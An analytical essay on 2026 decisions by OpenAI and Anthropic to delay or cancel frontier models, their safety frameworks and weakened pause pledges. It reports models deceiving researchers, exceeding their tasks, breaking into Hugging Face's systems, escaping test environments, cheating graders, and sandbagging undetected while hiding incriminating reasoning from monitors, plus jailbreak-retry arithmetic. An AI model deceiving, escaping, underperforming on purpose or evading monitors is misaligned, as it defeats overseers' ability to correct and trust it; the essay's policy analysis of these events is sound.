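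A developer that limits access to a model can also still earn money from it, because vetted defenders are good customers. OpenAI wants to sell its models to companies that are defending themselves against hackers and considers these sales a critical source of revenue, Fortune (2026) reported. On November 5 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for finding software flaws. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes it as built to stay within the scope of its assignment.

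Ordinary customers received Astra with several layers of protection. OpenAI trained it to refuse dangerous hacking requests, and to refuse more of them when an account looks risky. Filters outside the model check for misuse. A separate monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and stops a task if the model seems to be exceeding its authority. In ChatGPT, the user can then review the action and continue. OpenAI warned that these protections would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work.

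In OpenAI's tests with hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would get past the model's own refusals at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the attacker would also have to get past the filters and avoid losing the account. Still, the risk from repeated attempts shows why OpenAI does not rely on refusals alone.

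### The model OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, but cancelled it at the end of September. During internal tests the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites the New York Times for the same basic reason, that the model did not meet OpenAI's safety standards. OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models that month.

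This is probably the best evidence for the weak version of the claim. OpenAI had a better model almost ready to sell in a close race, and it gave up the launch because of how the model behaved. It also wasn't obvious that the fault would have driven customers away, at least at first. Karnofsky worried that a developer would train away the visible faults and sell the model with the rest.

OpenAI lost less than the word "cancelled" suggests, though. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) called the decision a delay, fairly, as it turned out. GPT-6.1 Astra had been planned for October, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, between 17 and 47 days after the planned date. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

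The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected responses from British researchers, who mostly welcomed the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli added that OpenAI had not released enough information to tell how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such decisions. OpenAI had set the standard, run the tests and judged the result, so outsiders could not tell whether the model had failed badly or had just missed a demanding target.

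### GPT-6.2 Astra

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, is at least as dangerous in the wrong hands as the first Astra. OpenAI gave both models a Critical rating for hacking, and their results on AISI's hardest simulated network support it. Both broke in without help in every run they completed, and both did original security research along the way. GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into that network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat AISI's small, weakly defended test network only in April.

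GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for the hard network was $168. Almost any criminal could afford that, so price offers no protection.

AISI's test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The result is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary customer can do with GPT-6.2 Astra, but a better one to what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what the model could do inside OpenAI if the protections there failed.

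OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model rated Critical once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decides when they do. The case for selling GPT-6.2 Astra to the public therefore depends on its safeguards. The monitor that stops unauthorised actions should cover this model, since OpenAI announced it for Astra-class models in general. SecureBio sent dangerous biological requests to the complete product and found that it refused them all.

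But GPT-6.2 Astra also resisted jailbreaks less well than earlier models, and Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI only partly fixed this. The decline would be modest in a model with ordinary abilities, but it is more serious in one that can break into a well-protected network for $168. OpenAI had cancelled one model for exceeding its instructions, then released another that was somewhat easier to trick. This fits Shah's warning that improving one thing in a model can make others worse.

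### Anthropic's November delays

On November 30, 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for laws that would slow the development of AI. It also announced several delays at Anthropic, which some press reports ran together. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), for example, treats the six weeks as a delay to a release. In the passages that CyberScoop and others quote, Amodei describes three separate decisions:

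1. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
2. It paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. This pushed back some launches, and Amodei gave no end date.
3. It delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited what staff could do with it while Anthropic improved its monitoring.

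Anthropic delayed training its latest model (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*) and paused the release of advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei said no specific incident prompted the training delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve the next model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what people intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

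When OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in the summer, Roon, a commentator widely thought to be an OpenAI researcher, asked for the next pause to come before a loss of control rather than after. Anthropic's six-week training delay is the closest thing so far to what Roon asked for. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a typical lead is three months, the delay is about half of it.

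That calculation holds only if the company would otherwise have been ready to start in November. One commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. A third pointed to other sacrifices, including moving many researchers from improving models' abilities to safety work.

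All three have a point. A fake pause would be risky for a company with so many employees who care about safety, but a pause can be real and still happen at a convenient time. Anthropic could settle much of the doubt by publishing how much computing power it had set aside for pretraining in November and what it used that power for instead. The release pause is easier to believe because it directly reduces sales. Anthropic began it around the time of its stock market debut, when a company would normally want to show off new products.

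### Repairs and patches

The pessimists in Bergal's interviews predicted that developers would hide a fault's symptoms and release the system again. Developers' decisions to hold models back in 2026 fit that prediction for some kinds of fault but not for others.

A model that criminals might misuse often has no fault to repair. The ability to find security flaws, for example, is also useful to defenders, and removing it would make the model worse for them too. Filters, vetted access and refusals are then a reasonable remedy, if they work. The Mythos hold and much of the Astra delay were about misuse, so ending them when the safeguards improved does not reflect badly on either company.

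A model that deceives people or breaks out of a test is flawed, and isolation and monitoring can contain it without changing how it tends to behave. OpenAI acknowledges this, writing that its monitoring cannot replace good alignment and that it wants future models never to set off the monitor.

OpenAI also tried to change the behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic both traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for cheating to get a high score. OpenAI changed how it graded its models during training, rewarded them for being honest about their own actions, and applied its main alignment methods at more stages.

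To see whether this had worked, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the exercise that had led to the Hugging Face breach and added chances to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's work, Astra also set off about half as many warnings of more serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

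These are big improvements, and a company that only wanted to hide the problem would not have needed to retrain the model. But there are reasons to doubt that OpenAI has removed the cause.

The first is that the test closely resembled the incident. After GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled, Barez said that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily fix the underlying cause, so developers need evidence from other situations. The simulation of ordinary work provides some, and there the problem was halved but not eliminated.

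OpenAI also found that Astra's misbehaviour would be harder to catch. OpenAI's monitors depend heavily on reading the model's written reasoning, and Astra can control what it writes there better than Sol can and includes less incriminating information. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in tests, it did so undetected. OpenAI stresses that it had instructed the model to evade the monitors and that it found no sign of a hidden code. Even so, detected misbehaviour could have fallen partly because more of it went unnoticed.

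The strongest reason for doubt is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model yet, but less than four weeks after that model's release, its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was failing tests for deception and for exceeding its authority. OpenAI had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on August 28, with the new safety requirements in place. If GPT-6.1 Astra came from that run, which OpenAI has not confirmed, the requirements did not prevent the fault from returning. Either way, whatever made GPT-6 Astra well behaved did not carry over reliably to the next version.

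The prediction of "hack around and redeploy" is partly wrong about these cases. OpenAI tried to correct the behaviour, and when the correction failed it did not launch the model. It also seems not to have found a lasting fix, because it has to check each new model from the beginning. Within seven weeks OpenAI produced a model that passed its tests, but calling the problem solved would require evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra also behaves well in situations unlike those tests.

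### Harm before any release

OpenAI's models were taking a test inside the company when they broke into Hugging Face's systems, so postponing a launch could not have prevented the breach. It could not have prevented Mythos 5's unauthorised actions at AISI either. According to CyberScoop, models from Google and Meta also escaped from their companies' test environments that summer.

OpenAI's protections were weaker inside the company than for customers. After retesting, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the breach. Its internal monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every test or training run in which models used tools. Testers often have a good reason to switch safeguards off, since they learn little about the abilities of a model that refuses every task. But the test environment then has to prevent the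 harm that the safeguards would have prevented. In these cases, the harm came from testing before release, which is usually a sign of care.

Holding back a release can even prolong this danger. If staff keep using a withheld model, the company's most capable system keeps running where it has the most permissions. To reduce that risk, a developer has to restrict its own use of the model. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever its staff run Astra with tools, and if the safety, security and research teams cannot dismiss a serious alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. Anthropic limits internal use of its new model for a similar purpose.

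Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei presents this as a small first step towards a speed limit on self-improving AI. Two weeks is short compared with the four months that Anthropic thought outsiders should wait in the Mythos case.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that serious preventative controls still seemed missing. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify. Limits on internal use are especially hard to verify because customers never notice whether a company keeps them. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture nearly the same access as its employees, so they may be able to see whether staff wait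 the 14 days.

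## Promises to pause and how they were changed

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic already had a model or a training run waiting when they decided whether to pause. Stopping costs the most at that point. With a safety framework, a developer is supposed to decide earlier, by writing down what it will do if a model reaches a certain level of ability, before anyone knows which model that will be or how much money it could earn. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months.

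In a post about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) describes the design as a set of if-then commitments. It has four parts:

1. A danger threshold, such as the ability to help someone with a basic science education make a biological weapon.
2. A test of whether a model has reached the threshold.
3. The safeguards that such a model requires.
4. A pause in training or release if the safeguards are not ready.

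The promise to pause gives staff a reason to build the safeguards early, because finishing them late would delay the launch. Anthropic says this worked. To meet the third of its AI Safety Levels, it developed filters that block dangerous chemical and biological content, and it activated that level's safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic says the cost was reasonable, so this was a fairly easy test of the promise.

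### One threshold, step by step

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has a threshold for automated research. Anthropic worries that AI which speeds up AI research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. It considers the threshold met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
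- AI progress is, or will be, twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained pace Anthropic has seen without such help. Automation must be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further.

Progress doubles when a developer makes two normal years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms each triple, a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9, or 81 times, so doubled progress would be an 81-fold gain in one year.

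The test turned out to be difficult. Zinner (2026) traces it through Anthropic's documents in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by a factor of less than 2. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, concluded from a newer METR report that Anthropic had already crossed it (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

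On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Acting on an expectation is sensible because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time that progress appears in test scores, but outsiders find a forecast harder to check than a measurement.

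Once a model meets the threshold, the policy has one list of measures for Anthropic and a more demanding list for the whole industry.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse or theft by outsiders | Research unusually strong security and get better at finding jailbreaks | Make a strong case that even a team backed by a leading state would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe |
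| Misuse by insiders | Record all critical development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour | Make the same case for employees, including the chief executive |
| A model with dangerous aims | Test models' behaviour systematically | Make a strong case that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself |

Anthropic's own plans consist mostly of work it can do, while the recommendations are results that a developer has to achieve. A company could complete all the planned work and still have an unsafe model. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

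The promise to pause is now the weakest part of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic promises to delay development and release as needed in two situations. The first is that it has, or will soon have, a model that meets the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is that there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither situation seems to exist now, since OpenAI is close behind and the safety of several other competitors is in doubt. Elsewhere Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

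In November, Anthropic met one of its most serious thresholds, but its policy apparently did not require it to stop anything. Three weeks later, it announced that it had postponed a training run and paused some releases anyway.

### What the earlier versions promised

In an earlier, stricter version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic replaced that commitment on February 24, 2026.

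The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels.

| Developer | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards | Delay if clearly ahead, or if all close competitors are careful, and otherwise consider it |
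| OpenAI | Release only models whose risk is medium or lower after safeguards | May "adjust" the required safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Put work on hold, or take other precautions, if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready | Adopting the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers do the same |
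| Meta | Stop developing a model that poses a critical risk until the risk is lower | Weakened or dropped by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute |

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) attributes the change to growing pressure on developers to release models quickly. OpenAI set limits on the clause in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

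These conditions rule out copying the least careful company, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. It may also change the clause again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical levels imagined in it.

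Developers can also loosen a promise by changing the threshold or the tests. In 2024, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Anthropic (2026) records in its history of the policy that the next version extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing made the tests worse. Anthropic revised its definition of the automated research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July definition, the threshold is not met if AI only keeps progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. Anthropic reasons that progress would be unlikely to accelerate in that case.

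Both changes are defensible, but together they show how much freedom a company has when it writes its own rules. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects developers to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even when it technically has not. Anthropic's November announcement is some evidence against the first prediction, since the company declared the threshold met instead of redefining it a third time. But this was easier to declare once crossing the threshold no longer required the company to stop.

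### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes its index twice a year to pressure developers through their reputations. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to June 3. In July, the institute published the reviewers' averaged grades, on the American school scale of A to F.

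| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The worst grades were for existential safety, which covers preparation for threats to humanity's survival. Overall grades fell from the previous edition for OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek, and rose only for Meta. The reviewers told Anthropic, which ranked first, to reverse its February change, and told OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell who at Google DeepMind, apart from the executives, could halt a release.

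One reasonable objection to the grades is that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks and several reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out. In February 2026, the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that one reviewer, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, has asked developers to prove that they can cut the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. A reviewer who applies that standard is unlikely to give a good grade.

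Some differences in the companies' grades may also reflect how much each company discloses. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and all received a D- or an F. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards.

The finding about the pledges is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones. But Russell goes further than the policies' wording when he says in the index that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies still call for safeguards, and Anthropic has to explain publicly why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks. The two companies no longer firmly promise to stop if the safeguards fall short and competitors carry on.

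### The case for not pausing alone

Anthropic's main defence is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. Anthropic wrote in the February version that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the companies taking the fewest precautions would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

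This defence holds only if pausing alone raises the risk from competitors by more than it lowers the developer's own. Suppose a careful developer's next model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a competitor's has a 3% chance. If a pause cut the first figure to 0.5% and changed nothing else, the total risk would fall from about 4% to about 3.5%. The pause would make the world less safe only if it raised the risk from the competitor's model above 3.5%.

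That could happen. The careful developer might need a frontier model to do useful safety research, or might need to be ahead to persuade others to copy its safeguards. But the size of these effects is a guess, and Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Any developer that thinks it is more careful than its competitors can use the same argument, and Karnofsky had warned years earlier that a company could easily convince itself of this.

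Anthropic gave two further reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. When the risk was unclear, the company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, though it had only a weak case for asking others to do the same.

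A single company may also be unable to put some of the safeguards for more advanced models in place. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security able to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels so that it could easily meet them. It says it instead rewrote the policy openly, before reaching those levels. This was more honest than quietly weakening the requirements, but it removed the pledge before it could force Anthropic to make an expensive choice.

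Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old promise was never as firm as people thought. He says the company could always revise the policy, and that the text specifically warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He admits that it was easy to get the opposite impression. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both accounts can be true, so outsiders have reason to read a framework's exceptions as carefully as its promises.

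### Publishing more and letting outsiders check

Anthropic has largely replaced its pledge to pause with requirements to explain its decisions. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway, it has to compare its safeguards with theirs. When that argument plays a major role, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision. The trust's members help choose the board and have no financial stake in the company.

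The roadmap goals are not binding, but Anthropic has met some of them. One was to develop, by January 2027, an automated method for finding jailbreaks in its filters against chemical and biological weapons that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished in October 2026, almost three months early. This is real progress, though Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

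Outside review is a better check. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. The claim may still be true, but without METR's review few readers could have known how weak the argument for it was. METR expected Anthropic to change the public report afterwards (METR (2026)).

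The review in November showed the limits of this approach. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw a lot of private information. They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR had the right to disclose the removal. The missing material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence that would help readers judge Anthropic's claim to have met its threshold.

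Anthropic's reason may be good, since publishing ways to accelerate AI research could make AI less safe. But readers still have to trust METR instead of checking the evidence themselves. A company can also become less transparent over time, just as it can weaken its promises. In February, Anthropic committed to sharing the unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July, it has had to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest of those staff get a version with minor redactions.

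Even a candid report affects developers' decisions about a release only if someone who reads it can penalize them for ignoring it.

### Shah's objection to commitments

Rohin Shah would rather have outside scrutiny than commitments. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded before Anthropic's February change, Shah described a commitment as a company's statement that it will do something in the future and will not change its mind. Shah gave two reasons for thinking commitments are a poor tool.

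One reason to let companies change their promises is that researchers learn. A few years ago, many researchers wanted to include more writing about AI safety in models' training data, so that the models would become better at safety research. Many now want to filter such writing out. A company that had promised to include it would be stuck with a policy its own experts consider harmful.

The other is that commitments do not bind. A company can abandon a promise it made in a blog post. Shah's example was Anthropic, which had already softened the language of its first policy. Shah approved of the softening and thought Anthropic should never have used such strong language. Google, by contrast, was very cautious about what it said. Shah thought its first framework gave the public a more accurate picture of what the company would do, though critics had called the framework weak because it never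 used the word "commit".

The events of the following February confirmed the second argument. The first is less convincing when applied to pauses. Choosing training data is a question of method, and methods go out of date, but a promise not to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards leaves the company free to change its methods as it learns. The difficulty with such a promise, as Anthropic found, is deciding which models are dangerous and which safeguards are adequate.

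Shah works for Google DeepMind, so Shah's praise for Google deserves somewhat less weight. The index also lists Google DeepMind among the companies that weakened their pledges. But Shah's main recommendation, to let outside experts spend a long time inside each company, would subject Google to more scrutiny. Failing that, Shah wants good scorecards. Shah's favourite is AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman was running alone, apparently part-time. Shah named this kind of work as one of two top choices for a career change.

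### A promise that depends on competitors

A promise to be careful only while others are careful can keep both sides careful, as in the repeated game between two developers. An unconditional promise gives a competitor no reason to hold back, because the developer that made it will stay careful even if the competitor rushes.

If one competitor's careless release is enough to end a developer's promise to pause, the promise becomes more fragile as the number of competitors grows. Suppose a developer has five competitors, and each independently has a 20% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is about 67%, so the promise will probably lapse even though each competitor is likely to behave well. It is also most likely to lapse when competition is fiercest, which is when the public needs it most.

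How much protection remains depends on the wording of each promise. OpenAI's clause still requires the company to be more careful than the competitor that triggered it, but this is a low minimum if that competitor has almost no safeguards. Anthropic's promise applies only if there is strong evidence that all close competitors are careful, so a competitor can release Anthropic from it just by being secretive.

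In June 2026, Anthropic called for developers to establish a coordinated and verifiable way to slow down or pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, according to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*. If auditors could confirm that every leading developer had stopped, none would need to guess about the others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October share filing as agreeing to admit outside evaluators on its own but treating most other ways of slowing frontier development as a task for the whole industry.

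The delays Anthropic announced a month later went beyond that position, so a loose promise does not always lead to careless conduct. But nobody outside the company could have counted on those delays beforehand, including competitors making their own plans and a government deciding whether voluntary restraint was enough.

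## Pressure from staff, customers and investors

Anthropic's November delays went further than its written policy required, so something besides the policy was influencing the company. A developer needs researchers to build its models, customers to pay for them and investors to finance them. Any of these groups can punish a developer for carelessness, but also for caution, by going elsewhere.

### The race to the top

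Anthropic's founders hoped to use such pressures to make the whole industry safer. The strategy, which Amodei calls the race to the top, has four steps:

1. A developer adopts a responsible practice and so proves that it is workable.
2. Some researchers choose that developer because of the practice. Amodei asks those who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down.
3. Once a few candidates have done so, those companies take more interest in the practice.
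4. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

Amodei says the third step follows "almost without fail". He knows what recruits tell Anthropic, but he can't easily see why another company changed its policy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) mostly likes this dynamic but doubts that the recruits' reasons are always sincere. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture, so they may cite a safety practice as their reason for joining even if their real reason is different. Competitors would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

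The race to the top should spread cheap, visible practices most readily and long delays least. A competitor has reason to copy a practice if losing recruits would cost more than the practice does. Suppose a company would otherwise lose 20 researchers a year, each worth $10 million to it. Avoiding that $200 million loss justifies publishing a detailed safety report, but not postponing a launch at a cost of $2 billion. The practice also has to be visible to recruits, who can easily check whether a company publishes reports but not whether it gave its testers enough time.

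### Practices that spread

Several practices did spread after Anthropic adopted them, but each had other possible causes.

| Practice | What Anthropic did | What followed | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Published one in September 2023 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within months | Governments were asking for them |
| Early access for defenders | Gave Mythos to cyber-defence partners first | OpenAI gave organisations Astra first | OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and defenders are paying customers |
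| Evaluators with nearly the same access as staff | Agreed to admit them in autumn 2026 | A White House accord recommended similar steps for the industry | Several developers' models had recently escaped from tests |

Safety frameworks are the best-known example. *Two Anthropics*, a 2026 essay on the company's strategy, points out that Anthropic may not have caused other companies to adopt similar frameworks, since all the companies faced similar pressure from regulators. The British government asked leading developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks.

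Mistral was one of the sixteen companies that made that promise, yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it an F for safety frameworks in 2026. Mistral is based in Paris and competes less directly with Anthropic for staff, which fits Amodei's explanation. But xAI recruits in the San Francisco area, as Anthropic does, and it got only a D. Competition for researchers probably helped the frameworks spread but did not make every competitor take them seriously.

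Weaker practices can spread too. OpenAI gave itself permission to adjust its safeguards in April 2025, and ten months later Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. None of the leading companies kept its pledge and advertised the fact, though at least one would have had a strong reason to if recruits reliably punished developers for weakening their promises.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, an anonymous critic, CA23 (2026), calls Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed but accepts that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

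### Does Anthropic have to lead?

Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that by racing to lead, Anthropic pushes its competitors to race too, towards more powerful AI as well as better practices. This race does more harm than good if, as Mowshowitz believes, even Anthropic's practices fall far short of what such AI would need.

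Suppose Anthropic's example reduces the industry's chance of causing a catastrophe by a fraction r, while faster development raises it by a fraction a. The chance is then (1 − r) × (1 + a) times what it would have been, so Anthropic makes the world safer only if

a < r/(1 − r)

If better practices cut the risk by 20%, faster development must raise it by less than 25% for overall risk to fall. Nobody has measured either number, so both sides of the dispute are guessing. Researchers also need enough time to work out how to control each generation of models before the next one arrives.

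Anthropic may not need to lead. Amodei writes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason to accept second place. Anthropic's argument that it needs frontier models for safety research supports staying close to the front, but not reaching each new level of ability first.

Anthropic might also use a lead to work on safety, by pausing once its models are very capable but still controllable. CA23 describes this as the plan implied by Anthropic's behaviour, and expects the company to have less than a month's lead at that point. On that estimate, even a six-week delay, like the one Anthropic made to its next training run, would put it behind its competitors.

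### Nathan Calvin's charges

The argument over Anthropic's record became public in October 2026, after the press obtained a draft AI safety bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, responded that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on October 19 that Anthropic was still not addressing the central criticism. *Dario Amodei says Anthropic held Mythos back for four months for safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei answered two days later in a long post.

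Calvin made nine charges, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists along with Amodei's answers.

| Calvin's charges | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic designs its own chips, has made computing deals worth $500 billion, uses Claude to lead 26% of its AI development tasks, and spends heavily on computing to speed up its own research | This is ordinary business, and it began before his call to slow the frontier |
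| It abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and wrote a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal deployment | The company needs flexibility |
| It told Congress that Claude's attacks on outsiders were mainly due to a misconfigured test, said "you can't do safety from second place", and circulated a bill that would override important parts of state law | The company could have handled these better |

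Calvin's complaint is that Anthropic is doing the ordinary business of a company in a race, so calling the first group ordinary business does not really answer it. The third answer is a real concession, though Amodei also argued that a company making many decisions will sometimes make mistakes.

Amodei countered by citing nine decisions from the past year that he said had made AI safer at a high commercial cost. Only some of them affect how Anthropic distributes its models.

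| Decision | Direct effect on distribution |
|---|---|
| Holding back the Mythos-class models | Delayed their general release |
| Strict safeguards against biological misuse | Models refuse some requests, including legitimate ones |
| Refusing to sell to companies controlled from China | Fewer customers can use the models |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Limits what one customer can do with the models |
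| Publishing long safety reports | Lets outsiders examine the risks |
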